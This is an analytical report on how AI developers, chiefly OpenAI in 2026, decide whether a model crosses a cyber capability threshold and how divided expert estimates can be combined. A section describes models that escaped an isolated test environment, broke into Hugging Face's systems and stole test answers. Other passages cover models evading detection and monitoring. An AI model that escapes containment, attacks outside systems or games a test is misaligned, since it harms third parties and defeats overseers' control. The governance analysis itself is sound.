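# Combining Divided Expert Opinion on Whether an AI Model Crosses a Cyber Capability Threshold

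## Cyber capability thresholds and why the verdict rests on expert judgement

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, including hacking, before release. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps people who defend computer systems, but it can also help people who attack them. Some developers have therefore written capability thresholds into their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set by a developer or a regulator, that triggers required safeguards or limits. When a model may have reached one, the developer faces a go or no-go decision about whether to proceed with developing or releasing the model, or to hold it back or restrict it.

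In practice, tests only partly settle whether a model has reached a threshold. Experts judge the rest, and they often disagree, so someone has to combine their judgements into one decision.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, in terms of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

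A model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (those with extra defences against intruders), or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. The main worry at this level is that there will be many more attacks of a familiar kind.

A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to use tools to find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in. The second way is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.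 A model could in principle qualify this second way without finding any new flaws, if it combined known ones in a way that nobody had prepared for. OpenAI fears that, at this level, a lone actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

At the High level, OpenAI requires tighter security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, its obligations begin during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

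These definitions may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching levels that it had largely imagined in 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It still used the 2025 wording in September, when it rated its model Astra as the first to reach Critical, which was one of its disputed threshold decisions that year. The same wording defines the top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law.

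Other developers take different approaches. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now relies on Risk Reports, which it has committed to publish every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on one of them, pointed out that the report had no chapter, formal rating or threshold for offensive hacking, although cyber findings led to more of the changes in the document than anything else. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of late 2025, set its cyber level at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

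### Why test scores do not settle the matter

Capture-the-flag tasks, a common test of hacking ability, are puzzles with checkable answers. The player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved their scores on such tasks from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using its internal set of these tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Astra, lists the set among tests that had become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the results no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

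Harder tests have problems too. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but OpenAI doubted the figure. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. Some of the perfect score may therefore reflect memory, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra also did well on that version and found two zero-days while doing it.

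Even a clean test score is limited evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because better tools, longer runs or cleverer prompts could improve the result. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also accepted that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. The difference between tests and real attacks is another source of disagreement.

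OpenAI also has not specified how many counts as "many" or how to measure "hardened", and its tests of Astra show how much the verdict depends on both terms. Its specialists tested the model, without expert hints, on widely deployed, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits. Its first successful browser exploit took 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the build they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release.

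The outside security firm Irregular also tested the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but none of those rated Elite. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Its difficulty ratings are rough predictions, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

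OpenAI's result and Irregular's can both be correct. A current browser with its normal protections is hardened in one ordinary sense but may not be "fully hardened" in another. Experts could also disagree about "many". One could argue that a browser and an operating system are among the best-defended software, so a model able to break both could break most things. Another could want to see results on power-station controllers and bank networks first. More runs of the same benchmark would not reduce their disagreement, because they agree on the scores but not on what the threshold means.

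OpenAI therefore leaves the verdict to people. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads the test results and either determines whether the model has crossed the threshold or orders deeper research. Under OpenAI's framework, the group reaches its finding through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It may consult outside specialists, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI has also used expert opinion earlier in the process, to interpret test scores. For three of its newer biology tests, it found it hard to say what score should cause concern, and set provisional figures with the help of a survey of 14 external experts.

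Expert elicitation means using a set procedure to ask experts for judgements, often as numbers. When several experts answer, an aggregation rule turns their judgements into one result. Before choosing a rule, it is worth checking that the experts all answered the same question.

### Three questions an expert may be asked

The simplest approach is to ask experts for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold. A verdict is easy to act on, but it doesn't show how sure the expert is or how sure the expert thinks one ought to be before saying yes. It also depends on how the question is phrased. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further, stating that the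 company believed the model met the threshold. An expert who thought the chance was 30% could have agreed with the August statement and rejected the September one without changing their mind.

An expert can instead give a probability that the model meets the threshold. This shows how uncertain the expert is, and it makes experts' answers comparable if they read the definition the same way. If one expert takes "many" to mean three systems and another takes it to mean thirty, they may answer 80% and 20% while holding the same opinion of the model.

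A third possibility is to ask about uplift, which is how much having the AI model increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. An uplift estimate needs a particular attacker and a baseline. If a criminal gang has a 5% chance of breaking into a network without the model and a 15% chance with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The middle cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to uplift for "small organizations", whereas the Critical wording mentions neither an attacker nor a baseline. An expert might therefore be nearly certain that a model meets the Critical definition and still expect little uplift from its release, because the attackers in question already have another model about as good. A model well short of Critical might also give large uplift to a gang with no skilled hackers.

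A developer cannot average the answers to these different questions. Suppose it consults three specialists about the same model: a browser security researcher, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their own systems) and an analyst of criminal gangs. The developer carelessly asks each a different question.

| Specialist | Question | Answer | Entered as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser researcher | Should we treat the model as over the threshold if we cannot rule it out? | Yes | 1.00 |
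| Penetration tester | How likely is it that the model meets the threshold? | 30% | 0.30 |
| Crime analyst | How far does the model raise a gang's chance of breaking into a hospital network? | From 5% to 15% | 0.10 |

The average is (1.00 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.47, but this is not the probability of any event. Suppose that all three specialists, if asked, would have put the chance that the model meets the threshold at 30%. Then they agree, and the spread from 0.10 to 1.00 comes entirely from differences in the questions they answered. If the developer's policy is to hold back any model with more than a 40% chance of being over the threshold, using the 0.47 average would lead it to block a release that the specialists' shared estimate of 0.30 would have allowed.

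The developer can still use the analyst's knowledge, but would first have to decide how much uplift, for which attacker, counts as crossing the threshold. The developer could then ask the analyst how likely it is that the true uplift is at least that large. The answer is a probability that the model crosses the threshold, and it can be combined with the other experts' probabilities if they used the same definition.

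### False alarms and misses

A wrong verdict is a false alarm if it places the model over the threshold and a miss if it places the model under it.

A false alarm leads to delay, restricted access and, at the Critical level, possibly a halt to development, all to guard against a danger that the model does not pose. Some of the harm falls on defenders. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it warned that the extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and it initially opened the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that agencies and businesses would lose some help in fixing their own security weaknesses while AI-driven attacks were increasing. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks for a model that it believed had crossed the threshold. A false alarm causes similar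 drawbacks with much less benefit.

If the verdict wrongly places a model below the threshold, the developer continues training it or releases it with safeguards meant for a weaker model. Attackers who get around those safeguards could obtain working exploits before anyone knows there is a flaw to repair. OpenAI's framework covers only dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so correcting the verdict afterwards may not help much. A model can also do damage before it is released. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

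OpenAI has sometimes deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to reduce misses, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. An aggregation rule also strikes a balance between the two errors, whether or not the people who chose it intended it to.

### Five answers to disagreement

Experts given the same question and evidence will still differ, and a developer or regulator can respond in five ways. It can average their estimates, in the hope that individual errors partly cancel out. It can give more weight to experts who have done better on questions with checkable answers. It can convene a panel whose members compare reasons, revise their estimates and try to reach agreement. It can report the split, so that whoever makes the go or no-go decision sees how much the experts disagree. Or it can hold the model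 back even if only one or a few experts judge that it has crossed the threshold.

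## How OpenAI's disputed threshold calls of 2026 were made

OpenAI's framework prescribes none of these five methods. In 2026 the company made several contested cyber decisions without one, about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and Astra in August and September. Its public documents describe the tests and the chain of command in some detail but include much less about what individual experts thought.

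### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The dispute that followed was about which safeguards this rating required. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped its protections against misalignment, or behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended. OpenAI replied that its framework requires these protections only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) recounted the exchange in Fortune.

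The wording partly supports each side. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI put the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk. In the next column, which lists the required safeguards, OpenAI calls for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use and does not attach that condition, which favours the critics. However, in a separate table on risks it understands less well, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy also reaches High or Critical in a tracked area. That suggests OpenAI did have the combination in mind.

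OpenAI's reading also made the outcome depend on a second judgement, about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing them. It has set no High or Critical level for this ability because it considers its account of the risk too immature. Two experts could therefore agree that a model was High in cybersecurity and still disagree about whether the extra safeguards were required.

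### The Hugging Face incident and the argument over Critical

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. They were taking a hacking test at the time and stole the answers to it. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, said the incident involved around 700 AI agents and more than 17,000 individual actions over a weekend.

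OpenAI staff had already faced a decision about whether to continue the testing. According to Not For Private Gain, they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the board's safety committee about the earlier failures. However well a formal panel combines opinions on whether a model crosses a threshold, it can only weigh the warnings that reach it.

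Three policy specialists then told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached Critical, or that OpenAI needed to explain why they had not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project (the July article spells the name Johnson), thought a plain reading pointed to Critical because the model had worked independently over a weekend and had combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued more conditionally that if the incident did not cross the line, OpenAI should say much more about how the threshold works.

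Johnston also pointed out that it was unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face would meet the definition of Critical, which refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI might reasonably require more serious ones, such as those that give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

The three critics had unusually direct evidence, because an attack on a real company is harder to dismiss as an artificial test. But they relied on public accounts, and the incident demonstrated depth more than breadth. It involved OpenAI's own systems and at least one other company's, whereas the zero-day part of the definition requires exploits for many hardened critical systems. The incident better fits the part about novel attack strategies, which does not require many targets, though someone would still have to judge whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether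 the strategy was new.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers and board committee oversight. The company published its report on 26 August, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published reports. OpenAI found that the unreleased research model had been the main actor.

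OpenAI never clearly settled the dispute about that model in its later announcements on Astra. On 7 August it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. This implies that the research model had not been designated Critical, but OpenAI did not mention that model or address the critics' reading of the definition in either announcement.

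### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra, a different model, had no part in the Hugging Face breach. After a few days of internal evaluations, and with the help of what it called "expert assessments", OpenAI initially concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day without saying who the experts were, how many there were or whether they agreed. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

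OpenAI also slowed its training. On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training through trial and feedback) for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development after a Critical finding until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said that it had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart, and that it believed Astra's safeguards were now strong enough for release.

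Critics objected that OpenAI had written the standard too late. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it did not. Not For Private Gain argued that the company was improvising its safeguards when it already needed them. A forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, argued that if OpenAI must halt development until it has safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and it has never published that standard, outsiders cannot tell whether it has met the condition for resuming.

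OpenAI may have made the right decision about Astra even if this objection holds. The company delayed work and described many of its new protections. But when a developer sets the standard after seeing the model, commercial pressure can influence both the standard and the verdict. If the developer published the standard beforehand, experts could at least debate whether a model met it without also debating what it should be.

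OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. General users received a version that refuses most offensive work. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced cyber functions beyond its first testers through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In the company's own tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The release decision therefore depended on the safeguards as well as the model's capability. OpenAI concluded that the model was over the threshold and that the safeguards made release acceptable, and an expert could have agreed with either conclusion while rejecting the other.

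The rating also led to a legal complaint. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assign each new model a risk tier in four areas, including cyber offence and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had published no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI had rated Astra only under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The company said it was confident it complied with the law.

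### What OpenAI published about the experts' assessments

In the expert-led tests of Astra, OpenAI barred its human specialists from offering ideas or influencing the direction of the work, because the Critical definition concerns exploits developed without human intervention. They only supervised for safety and checked the results, whereas a person doing ordinary vulnerability research with AI would suggest where to look and steer the model away from dead ends. Astra received the targets' source code and common research tools, and it could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of a task.

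Besides the browser exploit described earlier, Astra produced a working exploit within 12 hours that gave an ordinary user account full control of a machine running a hardened operating system. This was close to the kind of evidence that Johnston had suggested in July might be necessary, and it gave OpenAI an answer to the question of severity, at least in Astra's case.

Much of what the specialists contributed could be checked, such as whether an exploit worked or, in the browser's case, that the build lacked some of the normal protections. It was harder to get from successful attacks on a few targets to a finding about "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's system card gives the evidence and the conclusion but does not explain how the assessors got from one to the other.

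The outside firm Irregular found further evidence of strong ability. Astra discovered zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let someone who had not logged in read and change data in a widely used database system. Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate across the ten was 59%. It was less consistent at evading detection, averaging 52% on a separate set of shorter challenges.

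OpenAI published its finding that Astra met the threshold in the same document as Irregular's statement that it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. As explained earlier, the two can be consistent, although the test results differed somewhat. OpenAI did not explain how it had weighed Irregular's result or say whether Irregular agreed with the Critical rating.

OpenAI did not report any disagreement among assessors in its cyber assessment. It also published no individual probabilities, no vote and no count of how many experts judged the threshold crossed. The experts may have been unanimous, or they may have been split and the company's write-up omitted the disagreement. The two cases would justify different levels of confidence in the rating, but readers can't tell from the published assessment which one occurred.

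OpenAI disclosed more about expert input in biology than in cyber. Besides the survey of 14 experts described earlier, it reported a previous survey of 20 and a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. Its cyber assessment included no comparable survey. Even in biology, OpenAI did not report asking the experts how likely Astra was to have crossed a threshold.

Outside testers can publish reservations when a developer lets them. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined how easily Astra could escape monitoring. It warned that its time had been limited, that it had not completed some of the planned tests, and that it was making no claim about the model's overall monitorability. If each cyber assessor had published a similar statement with a verdict on the threshold, the statements would have shown whether OpenAI's conclusion was widely shared.

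### Who makes the final decision at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group works from a Capabilities Report, which compiles the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. After the group judges the model's capability, it assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision.

| Who | Role in the decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
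| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses capability and safeguards, and recommends what to do | Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it |
| Chair of the group | Makes any final decision that the group needs | Leadership appoints the Chair |
| Chief executive or designee | Makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board can reverse the decision |
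| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees the process and can demand information | Its members are part-time |

The framework contains no voting rule for the Safety Advisory Group. If members disagree, the Chair can decide, so the Chair's judgement serves as the aggregation rule. One Chair could be persuaded by a single member's warning and recommend holding a model back against everyone else's wishes, while another Chair with the same members and evidence could side with the majority. This flexibility may help when one member has knowledge that the others lack, but it makes the group's decisions hard to predict or audit.

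No rule requires the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to record dissent, either. OpenAI committed to document the reports that the group receives, along with "SAG's decision and reasoning". The recorded reasoning might include minority views, but a record of the winning argument alone would satisfy the wording. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework, but neither right guarantees that they will learn how divided the group was.

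Outside experts' opinions have a slightly clearer route, because any the group receives must be included in the analysis it considers. An outside expert's objection should therefore reach the people making the recommendation. However, the group does not have to pass the objection on in full to the chief executive, and OpenAI does not have to publish it.

In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven specialists graded the companies, and the institute published the mean of their grades but kept the individual grades confidential. The panel used evidence up to 3 June, so the recommendation did not depend on the Hugging Face disclosure.

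The proposal to make the group's decisions binding addresses a conflict of interest, because the chief executive answers for the company's commercial success as well as its safety and can currently release a model that the group wanted to hold back. But the executive would keep much of their influence if leadership continued to appoint the members and the Chair. The Chair would also gain considerably more power, since the Chair could settle a split and nobody in management could overrule the result. A group with binding authority would probably need its own voting rule and more independent appointments.

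The board committee provides a check outside management, and there is some evidence that it has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more information had ended up causing delays many other times, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but not whether a disagreement about a cyber threshold has ever been the reason.

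The committee's formal powers are stronger than the 2025 framework suggests. When OpenAI restructured later that year, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured an agreement that lets the committee require extra safeguards or stop a release. The committee is part of the nonprofit's board, which is supposed to oversee the company, but as of September 2026 Kolter was the only member of that board who did not also sit on the company's. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff for this oversight. Part-time directors without technical staff would struggle to challenge a cyber assessment, particularly if the version they received included no dissenting opinions.

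### Changes to the review process after August

In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks from its models, and reassigned the work to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an incident monitor entry, records the change, but its summary is AI-generated and gives little detail. The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, so the reorganisation did not in itself change who makes recommendations, but it could affect the evidence the group receives. Spreading the work across several teams might bring in more points of view, or it might leave nobody responsible for flagging a worrying result that falls between teams.

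OpenAI then began introducing reviews at earlier points. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

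OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a broader process on 18 November. The company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞 reported that the reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. OpenAI must test a model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it before employees can use it outside the isolated research environment. Before public release, the company runs further safety tests and re-examines warnings from internal use. It also brings in third-party testers for its most capable models.

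These stages should give experts more than one chance to raise concerns. A reviewer who loses the argument before internal deployment can raise it again with evidence from employees' use of the model. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage, which leaves some discretion over which decisions it examines. The board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI has adopted an explicit rule for disagreements about whether to publish a safety incident. Any employee can propose publication, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The rule does not cover how the group should handle divided opinion about a capability threshold.

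Outside assessors are also gaining a more regular role. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include protocols for resolving disputes and publishing findings. These assessments do not address whether a model meets the Critical cyber definition, but a similar arrangement could let cyber specialists publish their own verdicts alongside OpenAI's.

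### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies accountability, meaning internal and external oversight, as one feature of developers' policies. The policies differ in how clearly they assign the final decision.

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on capability thresholds. If they decided to proceed with a release, they had to send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. They also had to send the capability report and the feedback from internal and external reviewers. Management made the decision, as at OpenAI, but had to share reviewers' criticism with people outside management. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around Risk Reports, so the 2024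 rules may not describe its current approach.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required an appropriate corporate governance body to approve the general release of any model that had reached one of its critical levels, but did not name that body. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute concluded that it was still unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. The institute recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

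## The case for averaging the experts' estimates

When members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group disagree, its Chair can settle the matter by personal judgement. A developer can instead average its experts' estimates. Each expert gives a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, a formula combines the probabilities into one figure, and the developer compares that figure with a cutoff it set beforehand. The right cutoff depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a miss.

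### Why an average can beat a single expert

The main argument for averaging is that experts' errors partly cancel out. Suppose nine experts estimate the same quantity, each is typically off by 15 percentage points, and they are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's. The typical error of the average is then the typical individual error divided by the square root of the number of experts, which here is 15 / √9, or 5 points.

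Averaging keeps some of its benefit even if the experts' errors are not independent. The squared error of the average estimate always equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, a measure of their spread. Suppose two experts say 40% and 80% when the right figure is 45%. They are off by 5 and 35 points, so their average squared error is 625. Their average estimate, 60%, is off by 15 points, so its squared error is 225, which is lower by 400, the variance. The squared error of the average estimate is therefore never larger than the experts' average squared error, and the reduction is greatest when the experts disagree most.

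The average can do worse than the best expert, who in this example was off by only 5 points. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) pointed out that earlier research had largely compared crowds with their average member, and asked whether relying on a skilled individual might sometimes be better. A developer can rely on the best judge only if it knows who that is before anyone knows the answer. If it weights the experts equally, it doesn't need to identify the best judge, and it avoids an argument about whether a browser specialist should count for more than an analyst of criminal gangs.

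Averaging also has a good record in other fields. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed the research and concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averages of professional forecasters' predictions became more accurate as more forecasters were added, although the gains shrank quickly.

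Adding experts may not bring the average closer to the truth, because one huge error can outweigh many small ones. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert panels that had answered questions with known answers, and found that a few of their percentage errors were enormous. Such errors are a bigger problem for estimates with no upper limit, such as the damage from an attack in dollars, than for probabilities, which cannot go above 100%.

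A developer can also commit to a formula before testing begins by publishing it along with the question, the list of experts and the cutoff. Anyone who later sees the estimates can then check the result, and an executive who wants a release has no Chair to persuade. The developer still has some influence over the outcome because it chooses the experts and writes the question, but it has to make those choices before it knows which ones would produce the result it wants.

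### The mean, the median and the log-odds pool

"Averaging" can refer to several formulas. The simplest is the mean, also called the linear pool. For n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

In a weighted linear pool, each expert's probability has its own weight, and the weights add up to 1. The mean gives each of the n experts a weight of 1/n.

The median is the middle one of the experts' estimates in order of size, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of experts is even.

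The log-odds pool takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 75% corresponds to odds of 3 (three to one). To calculate the pool, one takes the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back into a probability:

L = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))] / n

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

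The mean and the log-odds pool give similar results when all the estimates are between about 20% and 80%, but they can differ a lot near 0% and 100%. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the mean is 25.5% and the log-odds pool is about 9%. They differ because the mean is calculated from the probabilities and the log-odds pool from the logarithms of the odds, and a fall from 2% to 1% is only one percentage point but roughly halves the odds.

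Averaging the experts' log-odds gives very confident experts more influence. Suppose four members of a panel say 50% and a fifth says 0.1%. The median is 50%, the mean is 40% and the log-odds pool is 20%. An expert who answers 0% would bring the log-odds pool to zero whatever the others thought, so a developer using it would need to set limits on the answers, such as 1% and 99%, and choose them in advance because they can affect the result.

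### SaferAI's 2025 pilot

An early study shows how these formulas work on estimates from real cyber experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot run for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The pilot tested whether experts could use a model's score on a hacking benchmark to estimate the probability that a real attack would succeed.

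In their scenario, a cybercrime group gets into a large American company with targeted phishing emails, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts considered only the malware step. In a previous study, professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without an AI model, and the researchers gave the experts that figure as a baseline.

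The experts then considered five puzzles from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of creating the malware with an AI model if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve.

The online workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Experts read a summary, wrote down an estimate, discussed it in their group for five minutes, and gave a final estimate. The researchers followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of a Delphi study in which experts talk to clear up ambiguity and share evidence but don't have to agree. They then combined the final estimates mathematically.

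The researchers invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two could not attend and two left after an hour. The researchers also excluded two people's answers after learning that they had misunderstood the question. That left five final estimates for each of the three hardest puzzles. A later Delphi study had nine experts.

The researchers had split the experts into two groups, placing colleagues from the same organisation in different ones. Both groups received the same material. They almost agreed about the easiest puzzle, but their answers were far apart on the two hardest. These are the means of the final estimates that the researchers published:

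| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model able to solve such difficult puzzles would help them a great deal. It also thought the harder puzzles resembled real malware work. Group B thought the puzzles were isolated problems, whereas real malware development is messy and involves many connected ones. It added that few people know how to use a model effectively for this work. The groups agreed on what the model could do in the puzzles but disagreed about how much that would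 matter in an attack.

### How the three formulas handle the hardest puzzle

For Frog WAF, in which the player has to get past a filter protecting a web application, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in Group A and 38% and 38% in Group B. The mean is:

(70 + 70 + 75 + 38 + 38) / 5 = 58.2%

The logarithms of the experts' odds are 0.85, 0.85, 1.10, −0.49 and −0.49. Their average is 0.36, which converts to a log-odds pool of about 59%. The experts' median estimate is 70%.

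The choice of formula can determine whether a model is judged to cross the threshold. Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a 60% chance of the criminals succeeding. The mean and the log-odds pool would put the model just under the threshold, and the median would put it well over. With a threshold of 50% or 75%, all three would have given the same result.

The mean of 58.2% may still be a reasonable summary, even though the closest expert estimate, 70%, is almost 12 points away. If the developer thinks that either group could be right, with a probability in proportion to its size, it should give Group A's 71.7% a weight of three fifths and Group B's 38% a weight of two fifths, which produces the same 58.2%.

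Those weights are hard to defend, though, because they depend on who accepted the invitation, stayed for the full workshop and understood the question. If the developer gave the two groups equal weight, the figure would be 54.8%. Weighting each expert equally saves a developer from judging which expert is best, but it gives more influence to whichever school of thought has more experts at the workshop.

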